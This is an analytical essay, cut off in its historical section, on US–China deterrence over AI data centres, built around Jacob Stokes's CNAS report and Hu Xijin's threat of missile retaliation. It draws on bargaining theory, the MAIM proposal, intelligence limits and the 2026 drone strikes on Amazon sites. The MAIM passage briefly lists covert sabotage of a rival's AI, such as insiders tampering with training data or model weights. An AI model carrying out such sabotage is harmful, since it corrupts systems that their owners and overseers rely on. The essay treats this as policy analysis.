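# Threats to Retaliate for Strikes on AI Data Centres: Deterrence, Signalling and Escalation between the United States and China

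## The September 2026 exchange and the ideas needed to read it

Training and running advanced AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. The companies that build the models keep these chips in data centres, which are large, fixed buildings with heavy power connections. Satellites can see these buildings, and bombs can wreck them. As governments have come to treat AI as a source of national power, analysts have asked whether a state might attack a rival's data centres to slow the rival's progress, and how the rival would respond.

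In early September 2026 that question reached the general press in the United States and China. An American think-tank analyst proposed that Washington prepare for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from reaching a decisive stage of AI first. A prominent Chinese commentator replied that China should answer any such strike with missiles, including a conventionally armed one fired at the American homeland. Neither man held public office, and neither statement was government policy.

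### What Stokes wrote, what he said and what the press made of it

The analyst was Jacob Stokes, a national security staffer in the Obama administration and now deputy head of Indo-Pacific security work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes asks how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He does not forecast whether or when it will arrive.

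Much of the answer is cautious. Stokes argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He describes China's own approach to AGI as messy and still developing, and doubts that Chinese researchers treat AGI as the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Most of his nine recommendations are ordinary policy work, such as keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development, tracking the inputs to AGI and opening diplomatic channels with allies and with China. In the two exceptions, Stokes wants the government to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI effort, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

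The word "intervene" covers a wide range of actions. In the body of the report, Stokes calls for the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physical force) measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes several passages from the report. Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". The executive summary and the introduction on CNAS's website do not mention bombing or strikes, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of 2 September, describes the report only as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides.

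He attaches warnings to that last option. He writes that bombing would cross a major threshold that the two countries have never crossed with each other. In the French translation that the programmers' site Developpez.com published in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he ranks it as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. Officials would have to decide which facilities to hit and with which weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war between the United States and China. He is considering a surprise Chinese breakthrough, and he includes strikes before or after China has AGI.

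Stokes then spoke about the report at an online event. An article by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 (SETN), *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026), dates his remarks to 3 September, US Eastern time. He said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared the task to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and reasoned "from the science to the policy implications". He was calling for agencies to prepare for a decision and left open what it should be, though an agency that has chosen its targets and evidence in advance can also act sooner.

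The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the document and the remarks together, and most later coverage derives from that article. The Malaysian reprint, The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), shows that the original headline included the word "consider". Other outlets soon dropped it. The Chinese news site Guancha's headline said that an American think tank "proposes attacking" Chinese data centres, in 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). A Chinese video news account, in 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), reported Stokes as asking what intelligence the agencies would need to carry out a strike, whereas the Hong Kong paper reported him as asking what they would need to justify one. A week later Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that imperative to a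 "Former Obama Admin Official", and the German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) said that the United States "should" bomb the centres. Anyone in Beijing who learned of the proposal through these headlines would have seen a more aggressive version than the one Stokes made.

The *South China Morning Post* also carried an objection from an American who studies the arms trade, William Hartung. He works in Washington for a non-profit called the Project on Government Oversight. He warned that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers, and called it "the height of recklessness" to hit them because of how they "might or might not be used" later. Stokes largely concedes the risk of war. Hartung's other objection is that the attacker would be accepting that risk because of a guess about what a data centre will later do. Stokes's request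 for better intelligence is a partial answer, but only if intelligence can settle the matter, and his own summary allows that the emergence of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable".

### Hu Xijin's reply

Hu Xijin is the retired editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*. He has a large online following, but that does not show how far his words reflect official thinking. 观察者网 posted its account at 07:41 Beijing time on 4 September. Hu replied at 23:24 the same day in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (胡, 2026), posted on a section of the Phoenix news site that carries users' own posts. The title translates roughly as "If the US militarily strikes Chinese data centres, we should hit back at targets in its homeland". Hu wrote that he was speaking as a private Chinese citizen and a retired media person.

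Hu was answering the sharpened version, and wrote that the CNAS report "openly advocates" extreme options such as strikes on data centres. But he also passed on Hartung's objection and told his readers that Stokes himself admits such action could drag both countries into full-scale war. Hu was worried by the kind of person Stokes is. He wrote that American scholars move in and out of government, so Stokes might one day be back in office, and that Stokes speaks for a circle that would do anything to keep American primacy.

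Hu thought Washington might risk an attack if its other means of pressure failed to hold China down, if it believed it could hit the data centres, and if it judged that China would not strike back militarily. Everything he proposes next is meant to change that last judgement, so that hardliners would not dare even to think of a strike.

Hu first proposes that China treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. Stokes's report allows for a limited operation against a few buildings, with general war as a risk to manage. Under Hu's proposal, China would decide in advance to treat even a limited operation as war.

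Hu says that China should begin its retaliation in the Asia-Pacific, choosing targets among the American military bases and data centres there, and that it is well able to hit them.

Hu thinks regional targets would not be enough and that China "must at the same time" choose targets in the American homeland. He would use an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can reach the United States from China and normally carries a nuclear warhead, but arm it with a conventional one. He wrote that such a missile costs no more than a few hundred million yuan, a price China can well afford to let the American homeland taste a Dongfeng, the family name of China's land-based ballistic missiles. The damage matters less to him than establishing the rule that an attack on the Chinese mainland makes the American mainland a target. Because he wants the regional and homeland attacks together, his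 plan bears little resemblance to an escalation ladder, and Washington would have no pause after the attacks on the bases in which to reconsider.

The last part of the proposal is a nuclear build-up that would go ahead whether or not the United States strikes. Hu wants China to pass 1,000 warheads, deployed and ready for use at any time, as soon as it can, because he thinks that number weighs on American minds. He cites the Pentagon's forecast that China will have more than 1,000 by 2030 and hopes the real pace is faster. He does not suggest answering a strike on a data centre with nuclear weapons. Conventional forces would be crucial in a showdown, he wrote, with the nuclear arsenal as the final card behind them. He believes many Americans still imagine they could force China to back down in a nuclear confrontation, and he wants a larger arsenal to end that hope.

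Hu ended by insisting that he did not want war. He argued that the firmer China's attitude and the fuller its preparations, the more likely China and the United States are to avoid a military showdown. He wrote that a retired editor should raise the subject because officials in neither country discuss such extreme showdowns in public. He hoped that a Chinese think tank would publish a counter-proposal to the CNAS report.

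The coverage of those days gives him some support, because it quotes no Chinese ministry or spokesperson on either statement, though an official may have replied at a routine press briefing. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), restated China's standing position that military uses of AI must stay under human control, but attributed the words to no official. It also noted that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but complained that open talk of strikes poisons the atmosphere. The other named Chinese reaction, also unofficial, came from Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute. A headline from 看看新闻全球眼 summarised his view that this was wild talk from an America that is getting rattled.

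Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A Taiwanese summary of the affair, 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), cites Reuters as reporting that the first formal bilateral talks on AI safety were planned for mid-September, before a meeting between the two leaders on 24 September. Stokes hoped only that both sides would call the discussions "constructive".

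### The basic ideas

Hu's argument relies on deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected result of acting worse than that of holding back. He names the act (a military strike on data centres in mainland China) and the consequence, and asks only that Washington continue not to attack. His threat is narrower than it first looks because he does not mention hacking, infiltration or theft, which Stokes also lists and thinks less likely to bring heavy retaliation. An American official who fully believed Hu's threat might therefore conclude that sabotage was the safer way to achieve the same end.

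Compellence is the use of threats to make an opponent do something, or stop something it is already doing. An American demand that China shut down an AGI project or see it bombed would be compellence. Such demands are usually harder to enforce than warnings not to act, because a government that gives in has to do so visibly, and the side making the demand has to set a deadline and then find out whether the other has complied. Stokes discusses strikes that would destroy the machines without needing China's agreement, and he proposes no such ultimatum. But preparations can act as a threat once the other side hears of them, and Chinese leaders who learned of an American target list could reasonably read it as a demand to slow down.

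A state can deter an attack by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker in return, or by denial, which means making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. The missile fired at the American homeland would be almost entirely punishment, because it would not protect Chinese chips and one conventional warhead would do little to weaken American forces. Attacks on American bases would combine punishment and denial, because aircraft and ships that could no longer operate from those bases could not launch a second wave of strikes. Attacks on American data centres would hurt their owners, and would also defeat the purpose of the original strike if the destroyed machines mattered to the American lead in AI. Hu does not mention the most straightforward methods of denial, such as air defences, underground data halls, or copies of a model's files stored at several sites, which would work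 even if the attacker did not believe his threats.

The threats work only if the attacker at least partly believes them. Theorists call this belief credibility, and it depends on the audience as much as on the speaker. A government may be able to fire a missile and still fail to persuade anyone that it would, because firing it would invite retaliation.

Deterrence also rests on assurance, the implied promise that the opponent will not be harmed if it holds back. An opponent that expects to be harmed either way has no reason to hold back. Hu's statement contains an assurance of a sort, since it implies that China will not launch a missile if the United States does not strike the data centres. His call for a much larger nuclear force has no such condition attached, so Americans who worry about that force would be no safer from it if the United States left the data centres alone. The American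 side has a worse problem of the same kind. If Washington might attack because China is getting close to AGI, Beijing can avoid an attack only by showing that it is not close. It is hard to see how anyone could show that, because the arrival of AGI may be impossible to observe.

The press correctly described the strikes that Stokes discusses as "preventive". A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. A government launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes its rival is about to attack. It looks for signs such as troops on the move or missiles being readied, and the case for striking fades if those signs do. The case for a preventive strike rests on a forecast about relative power, which the rival can't refute by behaving peacefully. Hartung's second complaint, about how data centres "might or might not be used",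 is an objection to preventive strikes in general.

Prevention and pre-emption can overlap. CNAS lists new military capabilities among the ways AGI could alter the balance of power, and an official who expected China to use such capabilities at once might describe a strike on its data centres as pre-emption. Chinese commanders who believed that American bombers were about to take off for those data centres would have a pre-emptive reason to hit the airfields first. A preventive plan on one side can therefore create a pre-emptive motive on the other, even if neither government wants a war.

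This is the concern behind crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. It differs from ordinary deterrence because a threat may keep the peace for years and still make a crisis more dangerous, if it gives each side something it must use early or lose. For example, the prospect of losing the bases on Hu's list gives the United States a reason not to start a conflict in calm times, but in a crisis it becomes a reason to relocate the aircraft, launch them, or attack the Chinese missiles that threaten the runways. Chinese commanders who saw activity at the bases would have to guess which of these was happening.

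Hu and his critics can therefore each be right about something. He claims that a firm threat makes an American strike less likely. A critic can accept that and still hold that the threat makes war more likely, because the chance of war depends on more than the chance of a strike:

P(war) = P(strike) × P(war if there is a strike) + P(no strike) × P(war if there is no strike)

A threat can succeed in making a strike less likely and still raise the risk of war, as some invented figures show. Suppose that without any threat there is a 10 per cent chance of an American strike, and that three strikes in ten would lead to war. The risk of a war starting this way is 3 per cent. If China then adopts Hu's policy in earnest, the chance of a strike halves to 5 per cent. But because China has bound itself to hit the American homeland, eight strikes in ten would now lead to war, and the risk rises to 4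 per cent. To reduce the risk of war on these figures, the policy would have to push the chance of a strike below 3.75 per cent.

That leaves out the second half of the sum, which covers wars that begin without an American strike. For example, China might attack airfields that it wrongly believes are about to launch a strike, or someone might mistake a missile test for an attack. A threat of retaliation can make such wars more likely, and so can the American preparations that provoked the threat. Nobody knows the true figures, but the equation shows what one would need to find out to judge Hu's proposal, or any official policy like it. One would need to know whether such a threat makes a strike less likely, whether it makes war more likely, and how large each effect is.

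## Why a state might strike a rival's data centres

Hu's threat matters only if someone in Washington might otherwise want to attack. The usual explanation is that a government might consider a preventive strike, despite the risk of war, because it expects to be much weaker than its rival later and doubts that the rival would then treat it well.

### Bargaining with a state that is about to grow stronger

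War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle two governments can always find a settlement that leaves each of them better off than fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell argue that many failures to find one stem from a commitment problem. Suppose one state is rising and the other is declining. The rising state can promise a generous share of whatever they dispute, now and in the future, in return for peace. Once it is stronger, though, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can force it to. The declining state expects this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good. This can happen even if both governments are well informed and would rather have peace.

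In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He asks whether the United States could promise China not to exploit a decisive lead. He finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind Washington once it had that lead, because normal international pressure would no longer work on a state that strong. One possibility he raises is to build the promise into American AI models, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a model without that rule. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

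An illustration with invented numbers shows how costly a war the declining state might accept. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would settle the matter for good. The declining state would win with probability 0.6 if it fought now, but with probability 0.3 if it fought next year or later. For that state:

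Value of war now = 0.6 × 10 − cost = 6 − cost

Suppose the war would cost it more than 3. A later war would bring 0.3 × 10 = 3 minus the cost, which is less than nothing, so the declining state would never start one. The rival knows this and can take the whole stake from next year onwards. The most it can offer for peace is to concede everything this year, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, and war now pays only if 6 − cost is greater than 1, that is, if the cost is below 5. (If war costs less than 3, the declining state also does better by fighting at once, so 5 is the threshold throughout.)

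A war costing 4 illustrates the commitment problem. Fighting would leave the declining state with 2, while an agreement that gave it 0.3 a year for ever would be worth 3 to it and leave the rival with 7. The rival could expect at most 4 from a war, so both would gain from the agreement. But in the second year the declining state could no longer credibly threaten to fight, and the rival could stop honouring the agreement.

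If the odds are instead 0.9 today and 0 later, war now is worth 9 minus the losses it brings, waiting is still worth at most 1, and the threshold rises to 8. The rise comes entirely from the better odds today, because a later chance of 0.3 was already too low to protect the declining state once losses from war exceeded 3. On this reasoning, an official who believes that a strike would almost certainly work now and that nothing will work later could accept very heavy losses. Those losses include any harm the rival might do in reply, such as firing a missile at the attacker's homeland.

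The illustration overstates the case for bombing data centres in one respect, because the war in it is decisive, whereas destroying data centres would probably only delay a rival. If a strike postpones the shift in power by two years, the attacker gains at most 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, even if the rival concedes everything in both years. The strike is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from it are smaller than that. A delay of six months is worth about 0.45 at most. Whether a strike makes sense thus depends heavily on how long it would delay the rival, as well as on how much power is at stake.

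### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting a very large shift in power. It argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else. The state might gain "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding all of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

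*Superintelligence Strategy* explains why a small lead might suddenly become a large one. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. The copies design the next generation with little human involvement, a process the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A rival that started a few months behind could then be too far behind to catch up.

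Fearon himself takes the opposite view of AGI in a chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To disarm a nuclear power, he writes, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps which nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even a superb AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also deploy decoys, move forces at random, cut its command networks off from outside connections, or deliver warheads by other routes. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

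Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects AGI to improve targeting and cyber operations, and accepts that it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he regards this as nothing very new in military technology, and he notes that building even a brilliantly designed weapon still takes factories, trained people and time.

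I find no demonstration in *Superintelligence Strategy* that its superweapons would defeat an opponent who was adapting to them.

Hendrycks and colleagues present these weapons as possibilities, and Fearon's point about countermeasures applies to each. He concedes that AGI could erode today's nuclear forces and that the scramble to restore them would be dangerous. Still, if he is broadly right, the case for a preventive strike is much weaker. Suppose the declining state in the illustration can use its nuclear weapons to keep three-tenths of the stake every year, however strong its rival grows. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so war is the better choice only if it costs less than 2.3, instead of 5.

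Fearon's technical argument may be correct, but leaders act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

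### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would stand by while a rival tried to gain dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state refrains from seeking dominance because it expects the others to wreck its project before it succeeds.

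They describe a series of steps that begins with espionage, to learn what a rival is building. The state can then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. If covert methods fall short, the state can launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants that the victim will notice. The next step is physical attacks on data centres, which they think are "likely unnecessary". The last is wider hostilities, including a large-scale attack on many data centres and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The bombing that Stokes discusses would belong to one of the last two steps.

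The authors believe that this standoff largely exists already, because data centres are so exposed. No current defence can protect a surface data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The authors want states to preserve this exposure by agreeing not to fortify their data centres. Governments would also build them far from cities, tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

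Leaving data centres vulnerable to attack has some appeal as an answer to the commitment problem. A leading state cannot credibly promise restraint once it dominates, but it can leave its data centres exposed while its rivals still have time to act. A firm threat to answer any attack with missiles, such as Hu wants China to make, would undermine this arrangement by deterring such attacks.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims: China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely); it would then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent); and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent). Each probability assumes that the earlier claims hold, and he multiplies them to reach roughly 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgement, useful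 mainly for showing how a plausible scenario becomes unlikely when it depends on several uncertain steps. Delaney makes China the attacker, reversing the roles in the September exchange, but notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals.

### What the attacker would have to know

A government trying to stop a rival's bid for dominance may fail to notice it, or may attack a harmless project by mistake. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that both errors are likely. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and total computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised at how much it had done with modest resources.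 Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, that work is spread across many laboratories, and that the spying itself could provoke a crisis. In one of his examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead and activates its sabotage plans.

Even good intelligence may lead a state to strike the wrong targets. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency recognises nine in ten of the real ones but wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the strikes launched on its advice would hit the wrong target. These figures are invented, but whenever the dangerous case is rare, even a small error rate can make most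 alarms false.

Agencies would also have to know what to look for. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A state could therefore move towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* similarly describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

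Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several of these critics. They name large-scale, fully automated AI research as a line worth defending, and think such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. They regard poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs as dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

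The comparison with the power grid is not very reassuring, because everyone would know if the grid went down, while automated research would go on inside a building and might look from outside like any other computing. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, since MAIM is meant to stop a project before any attack takes place. But that makes the intelligence problem harder, because a state acting in advance has to predict what its rival's project will become, while a retaliating state needs to know only that it was attacked and by whom.

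Even perfect information might not give a threatened state a reason to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that giving up an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as having it wrecked, so a determined government might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because it would push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that a rival that hardened its sites and refused all inspection would reveal its hostile intentions. That inference is doubtful, because a government that merely feared bombing would harden its sites too.

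### Root's model of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Philip Root published in June 2026, treats the contest as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In this model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries adopt a policy of sabotage.

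In a hypothetical example, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and mutual sabotage 1. A country that sabotages a restrained rival gets 4, and its victim gets 0. The United States does better by sabotaging whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0). China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition increases instability. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who will meet again can often keep the peace by threatening to punish a betrayal. But that threat is much weaker if one side might win outright before the next round. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or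 systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, the race itself threatens both sides with great-power war and loss of control over the AI, so even the front-runner has reason to prefer a joint halt. In the invented payoffs, this corresponds to lowering the reward for lone sabotage from 4 to 2. A country then does better on average by holding back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

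The disagreement is therefore mostly about the payoffs, which neither game can determine. A government that sees sole possession of AGI as a prize will find Root's early rounds persuasive. Katzke and Futerman describe the position of a government that thinks sole possession would endanger the owner, and Root's final version moves towards their view. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, accordingly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

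### What Iran's strikes on Amazon achieved

Until 2026, analysts could only guess at the effect of bombing large commercial data centres. On 1 March that year, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

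Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates and caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. About 60 cloud services went down. Late on Monday, Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026).

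Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that one failure does not spread, but two of the three zones in the Emirates were offline at the same time. In a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. An attacker can evidently shut down a data centre long before destroying every machine in it.

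Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon immediately warned recovery would be "prolonged". Iranian drones and missiles then hit the company's sites several more times. By the time the United States and Iran reached an uneasy truce, Amazon still expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

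These strikes support one claim by MAIM's advocates, that data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend. They give much less support to the idea that a limited strike could remove a rival's AI programme. Iran hit ordinary cloud facilities in third countries, and even after repeated attacks the outage was expected to last months. In the earlier illustration, a delay of that length is worth less than half of one year's stake. It could be worth more if the two countries were very close in capability. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay could have changed who was ahead. An attacker could also prolong the outage by continuing to bomb, but it would then be fighting the war that a limited strike was meant to avoid.

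### American and Chinese data centres as targets

How much an attack could achieve also depends on how widely a country's computing power is spread. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers inside could use. Blurred fans and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

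The size estimate is in H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Horinger has about 81,000, with a 90 per cent confidence range from 36,000 to 141,000. Outside observers can therefore find such a site, see that it is operating and estimate its size within a factor of about two. The pictures do not show what its chips are computing, and Arnold's critique depends on this limit.

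SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world. The comparison below draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger* (both 2026).

| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Electrical power for computers | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Projected computing power | 1,824,000 in early 2027 | 141,000 in early 2028 |

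Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 and only a small share of China's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power there, which implies a total of about two million. Destroying Horinger would have removed about 4 per cent of that. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, so the three together may hold about an eighth of China's total. An attacker who wanted to cripple Chinese AI would therefore have to hit many sites, and the strike would no longer look limited.

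*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data-centre facilities in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Those totals cover all kinds of data centre, and an attacker interested in AI could ignore most of them if it knew which ones were used for AI. Chinese companies also lease capacity abroad and rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers. American strikes on China would not destroy those chips, though Washington might be able to cut off Chinese access to many of them by regulation.

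China could replace data centre buildings quickly, but replacing the chips would be harder. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese firms routinely complete 100-megawatt facilities in under a year. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and American export controls limit what China can buy. Destroyed chips may therefore take longer to replace in China than in the United States, which is the best argument that a strike could cause lasting delay.

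A strike on China's data centres would not erase what its researchers know, or a finished model if anyone had stored a copy of the weights elsewhere. A copy needs far less space and power than the machines that produced it. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers can move training to other facilities and may learn to spread it over many small ones. The surviving chips might run an existing model more slowly or for fewer users, but China would still have the capability. A strike would do more damage early in training than after the model was complete, but the evidence of danger is also weakest early in training.

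The United States has more to lose in an exchange of such attacks. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. American capacity is also increasingly concentrated in very large sites. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, which several AI developers use, has more than half as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025, on the figures above.

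These proportions suggest that the United States has little reason to launch a preventive strike. If computing power decides the race, the United States is far ahead, and China is the declining state with the motive to attack. Washington would have a motive mainly if China made a surprise breakthrough, which is the case that worries Stokes. But if China reached AGI first with a tenth of the world's computing power, it would probably have done so through better methods, which would survive the bombing of its data centres.

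## Threatened strikes on China's nuclear programme, 1963 to 1969

Twice in the 1960s, a much stronger power considered destroying China's nuclear weapons programme. American officials studied an attack in 1963 and 1964, mostly in secret, but let China test its first atomic bomb. In 1969, during a border conflict, the Soviet Union let Beijing know that it might strike China's nuclear sites, and Beijing agreed to the talks Moscow wanted. These are the closest precedents for the September 2026 exchange because in both cases a rival feared a Chinese technology programme. In 1969, Chinese leaders also responded much as Hu does, by warning that a raid would mean war.

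### American plans for an attack

China's leader, Mao Zedong, approved the nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace how Washington reacted once a Chinese bomb looked likely. In January 1963 national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

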